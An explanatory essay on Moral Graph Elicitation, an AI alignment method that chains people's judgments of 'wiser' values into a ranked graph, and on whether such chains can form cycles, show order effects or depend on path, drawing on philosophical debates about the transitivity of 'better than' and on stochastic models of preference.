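# Cycles, order effects and path dependence in chains of judged value upgrades

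## How value upgrades are judged and chained together

A value upgrade is a move from one value to another that a judge accepts as a gain in wisdom. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to behave as people would want. One group of alignment researchers has proposed building a moral guide for AI systems out of such moves. Judges look at two values and decide whether the second is wiser than the first in a given kind of situation. An algorithm links their verdicts into chains and picks out the values that the chains lead to, and developers would then train a system to act on those values. The chaining matters because a series of upgrades could lead back to the value it started from, or could end at a different value because the judge met the options in a different order.

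Nobody has an answer key for training a system to advise someone who is considering an abortion, as they would for arithmetic, and people who tried to write one would soon disagree about what goes in it. But a person who can't name the best value may still recognise an improvement on one they used to live by. A parent who once relied on discipline and now tries to make their children curious can be quite sure of having learned something, even without a theory of the good. Charles Taylor, a philosopher whose work underlies the proposal, describes moral learning in roughly this way, with people justifying a step by comparing it with where they stood before, without appealing to an ultimate principle.

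Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned this idea into a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation. It produces a moral graph, a network whose nodes are values. An arrow from one value to another records that people accepted the move as an upgrade in a certain context. The three researchers rejected simpler methods, such as voting on values or averaging them. They argue that people improve their values as they meet new situations, and that averaging would stop this learning.

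They also hope that a very capable AI could eventually propose new upgrades for people to check one at a time. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the work, set three conditions for this in *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), its first report on the method. The AI must not be able to invent good-sounding reasons for any upgrade it chooses, people must be able to check the reasons, and a series of sound upgrades must not add up to a "biased or bizarre" graph. The last condition is a problem for this plan because checking each upgrade individually does not ensure that it is met.

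### From interview to values card

For their trial, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

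Most people start with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks for a personal story, a role model, or the good thing that the rule protects. It is trying to find out what the person pays attention to when choosing, though only some of those criteria count towards a value. For example, when choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. The first check is merely useful, but the second connects to something you care about beyond the evening's logistics, so it can form part of a value. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of such criteria that people often use together.

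The chatbot writes up the result as a values card, with a title and a short list of things to attend to. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and, after a long exchange, accepted a card titled "Religious Adherence", but only for use with fellow Christians. In all, 97% of participants reached the stage of having a card.

Two people rarely word a value alike, so the software next looks for duplicates. It finds existing cards close in meaning to the new one, and a language model decides whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards count as the same only if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things, and if the cards match in their level of detail. When the researchers later asked participants about the merged cards, 95% felt well represented.

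How the software merges values affects whether anyone can find a cycle. A chain is recorded as returning to its starting value only if the software matches that value to its first appearance. If it merges too little, a loop will look like a long series of upgrades, because reworded versions of the same value count as new ones. If it merges too much, a real refinement of the first value will count as a return to it.

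### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues use their own definition of "wiser". A person $p$ considers value $v_a$ wiser than value $v_b$ for a context $c$ if, having learned to choose by $v_a$, $p$ no longer needs to choose by $v_b$ in $c$. There has to be a reason for this, such as that $v_a$ "clarified what was really important about" $v_b$, or that it balanced $v_b$ adequately with other important values.

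Each verdict is one person's claim that, in one context, the new value makes the old one redundant. Liking the new value better is not sufficient. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), the institute's earlier design post for the method, says more bluntly that the wiser consideration is the more comprehensive one and that considering it alone is enough.

Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish a gain in wisdom from a shift in focus, and their parenting question produced an example of each. Participants agreed that, when motivation is the issue, igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than instilling discipline. Both values aim at something like a sense of achievement, and curiosity is the more effective way to reach it. Participants found no upgrade in either direction between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moved from the first to the second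 would have decided that something else is important, which is a shift in focus rather than an upgrade.

The distinction is hard to apply because almost any two values share a good if someone describes that good loosely enough. In this procedure, a language model writes the description.

### Stories, votes and arrows

GPT-4 first groups values that could plausibly be more or less wise versions of each other. For a pair from one group, it then answers a series of prompts, in order, about what both values were really about, what the move from the first to the second clarified about the first, and what became of each item on the first value's card. From these notes it writes a transition story, a short account of a fictional person who has made the move. In the story that leads from discipline to curiosity, the narrator sticks to routines and ends up exhausted. After a chat with a friend about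 astronomy, the narrator spends hours reading happily, without having to force it.

Each participant read three such stories, picked for their closeness to the participant's own value, and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. They could answer yes, no or not sure. (*OpenAI x DFT* lists four answers for the same trial, including a decrease in wisdom and an unrelated concern.)

Participants judge a character in a story that GPT-4 has written to make the change look like a gain, so they never apply the definition themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a yes doesn't guarantee that the voter means "wiser" in the paper's sense, and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway people. One check would be to write the opposite story as well, in which someone drifts from one enthusiasm to the next until discipline gives them something to be proud of,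 and count how many people accept both.

In the 2024 paper, a pair of values gets an arrow if a majority agree that the second is wiser. The rules in the institute's 2023 report were stricter. The institute discarded a pair if a substantial minority saw the upgrade running the other way, or if the answers were spread too widely across the options. It also left out any arrow that would make a loop, so its graph can't be evidence that the underlying judgments don't loop.

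The 2023 report has 71 candidate arrows with enough votes, and the institute dropped 2 of them because people disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper has 100 arrows among 85 values, and one small cycle whose arrows the researchers ignored when they ranked the values.

The data are thin. Five hundred people reading three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, or 15 per arrow, even if every vote went to a pair that ended up with an arrow. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, so the arrows cover fewer than 3 in every 100. Many of the missing pairs surely involve values about unrelated topics, such as weapons and homework. But the graph has no verdict for most pairs, so any comparison between them has to come from chaining.

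### Counting votes along a chain

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm first devised for ranking web pages, to find the winning values in each context. PageRank gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph, values replace pages and arrows replace links, so support for one value also counts toward the values further along the chain.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* gives an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has said nothing about Carla's value, but the institute suggests that her vote might reasonably count for it because she has endorsed Betty's judgment in this part of the graph, and Betty's judgment favours Carla. The institute adds that this seems "especially fair" if the graph is acyclic, meaning that it has no loops. Klingefjord and colleagues compare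 this approach to filling an unusual job by asking everybody for a referral and then following the referrals.

The analogy with referrals is slightly imperfect, because a referral expresses trust in a person. Alice accepted a move from one values card to another, which is not quite the same as trusting Betty's opinion about which card comes next. Also, in the trial, the people who voted on an arrow did not have to be the people whose values it connected.

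Chaining seems to achieve something that a plain vote count doesn't. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the value voiced most often by women with relevant experience. As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method surfaces expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. This is only one value on one question, but it shows how much the links between values affect the ranking.

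All of this depends on transitivity, meaning that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that they assume "a level of transitivity". They write that this "seems to hold" for at least one step, and that evaluating it properly needs more research.

The evidence for that one step comes from a follow-up question. The researchers showed participants their own value beside two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. Of those asked, 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. This is encouraging for single arrows, since people mostly accept the crowd's ranking of the values next to their own. But it hardly tests transitivity, which would require asking whether someone who accepts the steps from A to B and from B to C also accepts a step straight from A to C.

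An appendix to the same paper describes the 89% differently, as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be closer to a test of chained upgrades, because the winning value can be several arrows away from a person's own. But it would be a test only if the researchers had separated distant winners from adjacent ones, and their own claim covers only a single step.

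### Candour, Tact and Comfort

An invented example makes it easier to see what could go wrong. A friend has written her first novel, it isn't good, and she asks what you think. Three values are on offer:

- Candour attends to what is true about the book and to whether she has heard it.
- Tact attends to the truth as well, and also to how much of it she can take in today and in what words.
- Comfort attends to whatever will leave her feeling supported.

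Someone moves from Candour to Tact because Tact balances truth with care. They then move to Comfort because they realise that care was always the goal and the careful wording only served it. Then they move back to Candour because real comfort needs the truth, and praise that people can't believe won't console them for long.

Each move has a reason that fits the definition. The first balances the old value with another concern, and the other two clarify what mattered in it. It's easy to imagine a touching story for any of them, but the underlying good changes from one story to the next. It is truth joined with care in the first, care alone in the second, and a kind of care that depends on truth in the third. GPT-4 works out what two values are "really about" separately for each pair, so nothing in the procedure keeps the answer consistent from one link to the next.

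Suppose one judge consistently accepts all three moves in this same context. The moves then form a cycle, and none of the three values is an endpoint, meaning a value from which the judge accepts no further upgrade. Asking more carefully won't produce an endpoint, because the cycle reflects the judge's considered view.

An order effect occurs when the way a question is presented changes the judge's verdict, and it needs only one pair of values. For example, when shown the cards for Tact and Candour, the judge might call whichever value comes second wiser. Or the judge might normally accept the move from Tact to Comfort, but refuse it right after reading the story in which comfort turns out to depend on the truth.

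Path dependence can arise even when the judge's verdicts never change. In a modified version of the example, the judge accepts only two moves, Candour to Tact and Candour to Comfort, and sees no upgrade between Tact and Comfort in either direction. These verdicts contain no cycle, and shuffling the cards doesn't change any of them. But a judge who starts at Candour ends at whichever of Tact or Comfort is offered first. Whoever chooses the first offer therefore determines the endpoint, without persuading the judge of anything new.

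A judge may also answer the same question differently a week later, even with the same wording and order. This is noise, but it can look like a cycle. If a judge compares three values in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair is wiser, there are eight equally likely sets of results. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction. A quarter of such judges would therefore look circular if asked about each pair only once, even though their answers reflect no view about the values.

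Repeating the questions helps distinguish real preference loops from those caused by chance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses choice probabilities, meaning how often a language model picks one moral principle over another, to check every group of three principles for transitivity at two thresholds, a loose one at half of the choices and a strict one at nine tenths. A loop that survives the strict threshold is unlikely to be due to chance.

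The American trial wasn't designed to distinguish these failures. Klingefjord and colleagues describe no step at which one person judges every pair in a set of three values, sees the same pair in reverse, or answers the same question twice.

The follow-up literature has not yet filled the gap. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues, including Klingefjord and Lowe, present Moral Graph Elicitation as a worked example of what they call thick models of value, which are structured descriptions that carry more information than a preference ranking or a line of text. One way they propose to get this structure is to admit a value only if it is a demonstrable, stepwise improvement on another. In their example, which is similar to the one about the novelist's friend, honesty conflicts with tact, and a more comprehensive value, respect for the person you are talking to, explains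 when each should come first.

They expect this requirement to help distinguish real improvement from drift under outside pressure. A cycle would undermine that, because someone could drift all the way around it with every step certified as an improvement. Edelman and colleagues repeat the 89% fairness figure from the 2024 trial and add no new test of cycles, order effects or path dependence. They list as an open question which formal properties anyone can guarantee for a democratic way of aggregating values.

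## Whether "wiser than" has to be transitive

Some philosophers would consider a test of transitivity unnecessary. If Ben is taller than Ann and Cara is taller than Ben, we know that Cara is taller than Ann without comparing them directly. John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that "better than" is also transitive as a matter of logic, because every comparative is. To be taller is to have more height, and to be better is to have more goodness. By the same argument, to be wiser is to have more wisdom, so if C is wiser than B and B is wiser than A, then C must be wiser than A, whatever people say in a survey.

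Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes the linguistic theory behind this view. On one influential account, an adjective such as "tall" relates a person to degrees of height, and someone counts as tall if they reach the standard for the occasion. Comparatives such as "taller than" then follow the order of the degrees. Nebel believes that "better than" is transitive, but he admits that proving this from the order of degrees would beg the question. Anyone who doubts this will also doubt that degrees of goodness form a single order.

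Some phrases compare two things without comparing amounts of anything. If you travel the short way round the globe, Los Angeles is west of New York, Tokyo is west of Los Angeles, Paris is west of Tokyo, and New York is west of Paris. None of these is true in reverse, yet together they form a cycle. "West of" gives a direction from one place to another, and no city has an amount of westness. Whether "wiser than" has to be transitive therefore depends largely on whether it is more like "taller than" or more like "west of".

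Even if Broome is right and "wiser than" has to be transitive, people's judgments of what is wiser might not be. Someone with poor eyesight could judge that A is taller than B, B is taller than C, and C is taller than A. In the same way, a judge could accept a chain of upgrades that returns to its start. At least one of them wouldn't really be an upgrade, but we couldn't work out which one by logic alone.

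### Comparisons that change with the pair

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have both challenged the idea that "better than" is transitive. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Temkin grants that the phrase is transitive as a matter of logic in one sense. But he thinks that in another important sense, one outcome is better than another if we would have most reason to prefer it, and that this relation need not be transitive. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he claims only that we might have to give up transitivity.

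Temkin calls the picture behind "taller than" the Internal Aspects View. On this view, each outcome has a value that depends only on what the outcome contains, and we compare two outcomes by comparing those values. Temkin argues that this entails transitivity, as Muñoz (2022) notes. On the rival view, which Temkin calls essentially comparative, how good an outcome is by itself may not settle how it compares with others, because the considerations that matter can depend on which alternative it is compared with.

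The main evidence for the rival view comes from spectrum arguments. In one of Rachels's examples, we imagine 26 lives of equal length, labelled A to Z, which are all neutral except for some pain:

- A contains one year of excruciating agony.
- B contains two years of slightly less intense pain.
- C contains four years of pain that is slightly less intense again.
- The duration keeps doubling and the pain keeps easing until Z, which contains $2^{25}$ years (about 33.5 million) of discomfort like that of a hangnail.

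B seems worse than A because the pain lasts twice as long and hurts almost as much. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on through all 25 steps. If "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A. But many people think A, with its year of torture, is worse than Z.

So we can't accept all three of the following: that each life is worse than the one before it, that A is worse than Z, and that "worse than" is transitive. Temkin and Rachels take seriously the option of dropping transitivity, and they can explain why it would fail. The pain in neighbouring lives is so similar that its duration determines which life is worse, but the pain in A and Z is so different that no duration could make up for the difference. Temkin similarly judges that fifty people with a severe psychosis would be worse than practically any number of people with a slight cold.

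Nebel calls people who accept the loop "cyclists", and he answers them by modifying the spectrum. He adds three years of ecstasy to every life, or however much it takes to make A neutral overall. D, which has eight years of pain not far below agony, is presumably still bad. Nebel needs only the principle that anything worse than a bad thing is also bad. E is worse than D, so E is bad, and the same reasoning applies at each step to Z. But cyclists also believe that A is worse than Z, so A must be bad, which contradicts its being neutral. This argument doesn't assume transitivity, so cyclists have to reject Nebel's principle or deny that anything is good or bad.

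Temkin questions principles of this form. Suppose someone starts with an evenly covered head of hair and repeatedly gains many hairs while the covering becomes slightly less even. The head might get hairier at each step, yet end up with a six-inch bald spot and no longer be hairy. Nebel sees no reason why "hairy" and "hairier" should follow such different criteria. He suspects that spectrum arguments are versions of the sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. A slight rise in blood sugar doesn't make a person unhealthy if something else about their health improves a lot, but enough of these trade-offs will.

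Nebel's reply is persuasive about pain, though he admits that he has no decisive argument for his principle. The reply is harder to use against a cycle of value upgrades, because a moral graph records which of two values is wiser, but not whether either is wise. A researcher could also ask judges whether each value is wise. Suppose a judge accepts the loop from Candour to Tact to Comfort and back, but considers Comfort plainly unwise when a friend asks about her bad novel. By the equivalent of Nebel's principle, the judge would have to call Tact unwise too, since they consider it less wise than Comfort, and then Candour, since they consider it less wise than Tact.

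### What the definition allows

These arguments concern ordinary words, but Klingefjord and colleagues defined "wiser" in their own way. In their sense, a wiser value B makes an older value A unnecessary in a given context, and this relation doesn't have to follow the logic of the English word. The participants, however, were answering a question in ordinary English, so Broome's argument might apply to that question but not to the relation that the arrows are meant to record.

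Applied to the friend with the novel, the defined relation gives this argument:

1. Once a judge has learned to choose by Tact, she no longer needs Candour.
2. Once she has learned to choose by Comfort, she no longer needs Tact.
3. So once she has learned to choose by Comfort, she no longer needs Candour.

The judge accepts the first premise because Tact also includes attention to the truth, and the second because she thinks the careful wording was only a means to care. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because Comfort leaves out attention to the truth, which is the part of Tact that had replaced Candour. If she still wants her friend to know the truth, she needs Candour again.

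A defender of transitivity would say that the second premise is false. If the judge still needs to tell the truth, Comfort hasn't made Tact unnecessary, because telling the truth was part of what Tact was for. This is a strict reading of the definition. If $T(v)$ is the set of things to attend to under a value $v$, the strict reading requires that $T(A) \subseteq T(B)$, so B covers everything in A. If C also covers everything in B, then C covers everything in A. The same is true if each new value has to cover only what the judge needs, provided that her needs stay the same along the chain.

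But few upgrades are this thorough. In the American trial, the card for discipline lists inspiring examples, role models, strategies, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The card for curiosity lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. GPT-4 wrote a story connecting the two that gave achievement and personal growth as the deeper purpose of discipline, but neither is on the curiosity card. A later upgrade from curiosity would only have to account for what is on that card, so achievement could disappear from the chain without anyone deciding to drop it.

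The definition permits this because it counts an upgrade if the new value clarifies what was really important about the old one. So there is a looser reading, on which B only has to keep what really matters in A. If $M(v)$ is the part of $v$ that really matters, B is wiser than A when $M(A) \subseteq T(B)$. This relation can produce a cycle even if the judge never changes her mind. To see how, suppose that the three cards also cover a third concern, the friend's freedom to make up her own mind about the book:

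| Value | What it attends to | What really matters in it |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | the truth, her freedom to decide | the truth |
| Tact | her feelings, the truth | her feelings |
| Comfort | her freedom to decide, her feelings | her freedom to decide |

Tact keeps what matters in Candour, Comfort keeps what matters in Tact, and Candour keeps what matters in Comfort. All three moves are upgrades on the looser reading, and they form a cycle. None of the reverse moves is an upgrade. Going back from Tact to Candour, for instance, would mean ignoring her feelings. What matters in each value stays fixed, so this cycle doesn't depend on the shifts from pair to pair that Temkin describes.

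The cycle in this example comes from letting each upgrade discard whatever seems secondary at the time. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles on questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, but this example has only one judge, and she isn't competing with anyone.

The definition also counts an upgrade if the new value adequately balances the old one with other important values, an idea that comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered* (2004), she asks how people can judge one option better overall when it is better in some respects and worse in others. She proposes that they rely on a more comprehensive value, which has the competing values as parts and determines how much each counts in the circumstances. In one example, a philosophy department has two applicants for its last place. Alyssa is original but somewhat unclear, while Bertrand is slightly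 more lucid and not very original. The department can rank Alyssa higher because originality and clarity are both parts of philosophical promise, and in this case her originality counts for more.

Many of these broader values have no name. Chang notes in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that this is typical of those used to weigh morality against a person's own interests, and that it makes them easy to overlook. In *All Things Considered*, she doesn't claim that every choice has a single comprehensive value behind it, though Okapal reads her that way. She doubts, for example, that anyone could weigh the beauty of the number nine against the efficiency of a corkscrew.

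If every upgrade led to a value that contained the previous one as a part, there would be no cycles, because nothing can be a part of one of its own parts. But a value can contain another without giving it enough weight. There might be thirty cards between Candour and Comfort, each giving the truth slightly less weight than the last and making room for a good deal more kindness. A judge might accept every step as an adequate balance and then find that the thirtieth card, which barely takes account of the truth, is no substitute for Candour. If she then called Candour wiser than the thirtieth card, she would complete a cycle. This is the spectrum argument again, with truth in place of the intensity of pain.

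A person who has lived by Tact for years may go on noticing the truth after she has turned to Comfort, but an AI system trained on the result would have no such history. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the highest-ranked value for a context and rating the system's answers by how well they follow it. If Comfort ranked highest, the system would learn from that card alone, and its training would leave out whatever was lost along the chain.

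### Moves that go only one way

The other half of the definition, about clarifying what really mattered, comes from Charles Taylor. His *Explanation and Practical Reason* argues that we can often show that a move from position X to position Y is a gain without first proving that Y is true. He takes the idea of looking at the move itself from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. For example, Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves without a mover, and they never managed to explain what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's theory explained both the cannonball's motion and why they had found it so hard to explain. We can convincingly describe going from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding, but not the reverse.

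According to Taylor, in everyday life we can sometimes recognise a gain even more directly, because we know that the move removed an error. In one of Taylor's examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has confusedly assumed that nobody can do both. Once he realises that the two are compatible, he is certain that he loves her, and he trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion. In another, Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he half believes that the eldest child deserves more. When he sees this belief clearly, he can't go on holding it, and he regards the change as moral growth.

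Going back would mean that Joe became confused again, so the move is a gain in one direction only. This test is more demanding than asking whether somebody prefers the new value, but it still compares only one pair at a time. One-way moves can form a loop, as flights from New York to Los Angeles, Tokyo, Paris and back to New York do. The moves in the table above are all one-way too. Taylor writes that showing Y is better than X establishes nothing about a third position, and that some later position Z may turn out to be better than Y. That leaves open whether X could be better than Z.

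Taylor could reply that mistakes don't come back by themselves. If every step removes a mistake and adds none, a person has fewer mistakes after each step and can never return to the value they started from, which had all of them. He also describes Y as "less false" than X. If this means that Y is closer to the truth, it is a comparison of amounts and is transitive for the reason Broome gives.

This reply rules out a cycle in which every step only removes errors. But a step that removes one error can also add others. Joe could lose his confusion about resentment and pick up a new one about jealousy in the same conversation. When the judge moves from Tact to Comfort, she stops treating careful wording as an end in itself, which may well be an improvement, but she also stops paying attention to the truth. She is more likely to notice the improvement because the transition story is about it.

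Taylor has another possible reply, which seems stronger. Part of Galileo's case was that his theory could explain the history of the one it replaced. By the same standard, a judge who returned to Candour would have to explain why she had left it. She might decide that leaving was a mistake, in which case the chain contains a false upgrade. Or she might say that she now values frankness as a way of caring for people, which she didn't before. Her new Candour would then be a different value from the old one, so the chain would not be a cycle. No participant in the trial had to judge such a return, because each story they read described a single move.

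### Values that are on a par

Sometimes a judge sees no upgrade in either direction. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses such hard comparisons, including whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Some philosophers think one must have been more creative or the two were equally creative, even if we can never find out which. Others think the two can't be compared, or that "more creative" is too vague to give an answer. Chang points out that they all assume what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. She believes there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par.

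Her case begins with the small-improvement argument, which applies to another of her hard comparisons, a career in accounting and a career in skydiving. Suppose that neither seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better-paid job in accounting would have to be better than skydiving, since it would be better than something exactly as good as skydiving. Most people don't think it is, because a small pay rise doesn't settle a choice like that. So the two careers aren't equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

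The small-improvement argument depends on the rule that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. Nebel notes that this rule follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as", and that people who reject the transitivity of "better than" might well reject it too. So the argument works only for people who already accept a fairly orderly ranking.

Chang then uses her "chaining argument" to show that such things can still be comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the hopeless one to Michelangelo. No small improvement in one respect should turn a pair that we can compare into one that we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Chang concedes that this looks like a sorites, but argues in the last part of her paper that it isn't.

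Whether or not she is right about that, parity creates gaps in a ranking, not cycles. A cycle needs an arrow at every step, and two values on a par get no arrow. The same is true of incommensurable values, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses for values that can't even be ranked. Klingefjord and colleagues already leave such gaps. In about 4% of cases, the conflict was real and they found no balancing value to resolve it, so they recommended neither value and left the choice to the AI system.

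Still, transitivity can fail without a cycle. Tact might be wiser than Candour, and Comfort wiser than Tact, while Comfort and Candour are on a par. Nebel notes that someone could consistently hold a view of this kind about "better than" without accepting a cycle. This matters for the moral graph because its ranking algorithm passes support along the arrows. Even with no cycle in the graph, votes for Tact over Candour would also count in favour of Comfort, although nobody in this example believes that Comfort is wiser than Candour.

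Gaps might also explain away the spectrum argument. If some of the 26 lives are on a par with their neighbours, then not every life is worse than the one before it, and the comparisons don't form a cycle. The philosopher Derek Parfit faced a similar series that runs from a population with excellent lives to an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living. His answer relied on imprecise comparisons, a notion that Chang compares with parity in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Hajek and Rabinowicz answer the same argument by allowing incommensurability to come in degrees.

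Nebel doubts that parity can stop badness from carrying over from one life in the series to the next. He argues that if a life is bad and a comparable one isn't, the first is worse than the second, so a life that is merely on a par with a bad one must also be bad. Badness therefore still carries over, even if some neighbours are on a par.

A gap in a ranking can easily look like a cycle if the judge has to pick a side. Someone who can't answer "on a par" might choose skydiving over the better-paid accounting job one day and the ordinary accounting job over skydiving the next. She certainly prefers the better-paid accounting job to the ordinary one, so her answers form a cycle even though her settled views don't.

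### When the context changes between steps

Some apparent cycles result from leaving out part of the question. A child can be tall for a kindergartener while a much taller adult isn't tall for a professional basketball player. Nebel uses this to show that we have to keep the comparison class fixed when we reason about who is tall. Upgrades also need a fixed context, so Klingefjord and colleagues attach one to every arrow. A language model writes these contexts as short phrases, such as "When advising someone in distress".

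Suppose the friend's novel comes up on three occasions. When the friend has just finished a draft and asks for comments, the judge thinks Tact wiser than Candour. When a publisher has turned the book down and the friend is in tears, the judge thinks Comfort wiser than Tact. When the friend is about to spend her savings on printing it herself, the judge thinks Candour wiser than Comfort. The judge hasn't contradicted herself, but her judgements form a cycle if all three arrows are labelled "when a friend asks about her novel". If each arrow is labelled with its own occasion, each context has only one arrow, so there is no cycle, and an upgrade from one occasion can't extend a chain from another.

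But anyone could remove any cycle this way, by giving each arrow its own context. Nebel considers a similar escape for cyclists, based on his earlier work on value that depends on a reference point. Before the writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, it would have been reasonable to hope that she would keep them. But given the life she went on to lead, and everything she came to care about in it, it may be reasonable not to wish that she had. Similarly, each step of the spectrum might be true only from the standpoint of the two lives it compares.

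Nebel objects that the judgments still seem to form a loop when we choose a neutral standpoint, such as that of someone deciding which of the lives to bring into existence. A researcher could run the same check on value upgrades by describing one occasion in detail (the draft is finished, nobody has rejected it, and its writer has asked for an honest opinion) and showing the same judge all three pairs with that description unchanged. If the judge no longer accepts one of the moves, the change of context was producing the cycle. If the judge accepts all three, the context doesn't explain it.

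## Testing a single judge for cycles

A judge who accepts all three moves in one sitting, with the context fixed, may have made a mistake. Suppose she ranks three values in a consistent order but answers each question wrongly with probability $e$. Her answers to the three pairs then form a loop with probability $e(1-e)$, which is 9% if she gets one question in ten wrong. Seven values contain 35 groups of three, so a judge with that error rate and a consistent ranking would produce about three loops on average if she went through all the pairs once.

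Even when a researcher asks about each pair many times, the number of loops in the answers is a poor measure of how circular the judge is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe two ways of comparing the numbers from 0 to 101. In both, the larger number wins every pair except one. In the first, 0 beats 2, which creates one loop (2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 2). In the second, 0 beats 101, which creates 100 loops, because every number in between completes one. Yet changing a single answer would turn either into a perfect ranking. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raise a related objection in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study by Kalenscher and colleagues of what happens in the brain when people choose in circles. They argue that the study's "index of intransitivity" had no model of choice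 behind it.

People also change their minds, which is different from making mistakes. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student called Jim lets his adviser choose where they meet. She always picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days they meet. On any given day, her preferences form an ordinary ranking. Over the three days, however, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three, so Jim doubts that she is rational. A judge of values could choose this way if honesty struck her as most important on some days and kindness on others.

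### Three models of an uncertain judge

To allow for mistakes and changes of mind, researchers ask whether an orderly judge could have produced the answers they observed. They write $P_{xy}$ for the probability that the judge picks $x$ over $y$ when she has to pick one of them. There are three common models of what an orderly judge would do:

- In the weak utility model, she has one fixed ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair.
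- In the high certainty model, she has one fixed ranking and follows it at least nine times in ten on every pair.
- In the general random utility model, she has several rankings and draws on different ones on different occasions, so $P_{xy}$ is the total probability of the rankings that put $x$ above $y$.

The older literature calls the condition in the first model weak stochastic transitivity. If the judge picks $x$ over $y$ at least half the time, and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time, she must also pick $x$ over $z$ at least half the time. The condition treats a pair where she picks the same option 51 times in 100 exactly like a pair where she picks the same option every time.

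The third model is a mixture of rankings, and it does take account of how large the probabilities are. Any ranking that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$. The rankings that fail to put $x$ above $y$ have a total probability of $1-P_{xy}$, and those that fail to put $y$ above $z$ have a total probability of $1-P_{yz}$. All the others put $x$ above $z$, so $P_{xz}$ can't be smaller than $1-(1-P_{xy})-(1-P_{yz})$. Rearranging this gives

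$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1.$$

If this holds for every set of three options and there are at most five options in total, a mixture of rankings can explain the answers. With six or more, the probabilities have to meet further conditions.

It may seem that a judge who passes one of these tests should pass the others. Wasson, Song and colleagues, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give two sets of probabilities that show otherwise, and both are easy to apply to the friend's novel. Imagine a judge who calls Comfort wiser than Tact six times in ten, and Tact wiser than Candour six times in ten, but calls Comfort wiser than Candour only four times in ten. Her usual answers form a loop, so she fails the weak utility test. But $0.6+0.6-0.4=0.8$, which is below 1, so she passes the mixture test. Over ten days, she could have held these rankings, with the wisest value first:

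| Days | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Comfort, Tact, Candour |
| 2 | Tact, Candour, Comfort |
| 2 | Candour, Comfort, Tact |
| 2 | Candour, Tact, Comfort |

A second judge always calls Comfort wiser than Tact and Tact wiser than Candour, but she calls Comfort wiser than Candour only half the time. That is enough to pass the weak utility test, but she fails the mixture test because $1+1-0.5=1.5$, which exceeds the limit of 1. Every ranking she could draw on puts Comfort above Tact and Tact above Candour, so she should call Comfort wiser than Candour every time.

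Both failures would matter in a moral graph. If a researcher drew an arrow wherever a judge usually favoured one value over another, the first judge's arrows would form a cycle, even though she never held a circular view on any one day. The second judge's arrows would form a chain from Candour to Tact to Comfort, and the ranking algorithm would pass support along it from Candour to Comfort, a move she endorses only half the time.

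Longer chains make this worse, even for judges who pass the mixture test. If a judge accepts each of $n$ steps with probability $p$, the inequality guarantees only that she accepts the direct move from the first value to the last with probability at least $1-n(1-p)$. If she accepts each step nine times in ten, this minimum is 80% for two steps, 50% for five and zero for ten. Over ten steps, she could therefore draw on an orderly ranking every time and still never accept the direct move.

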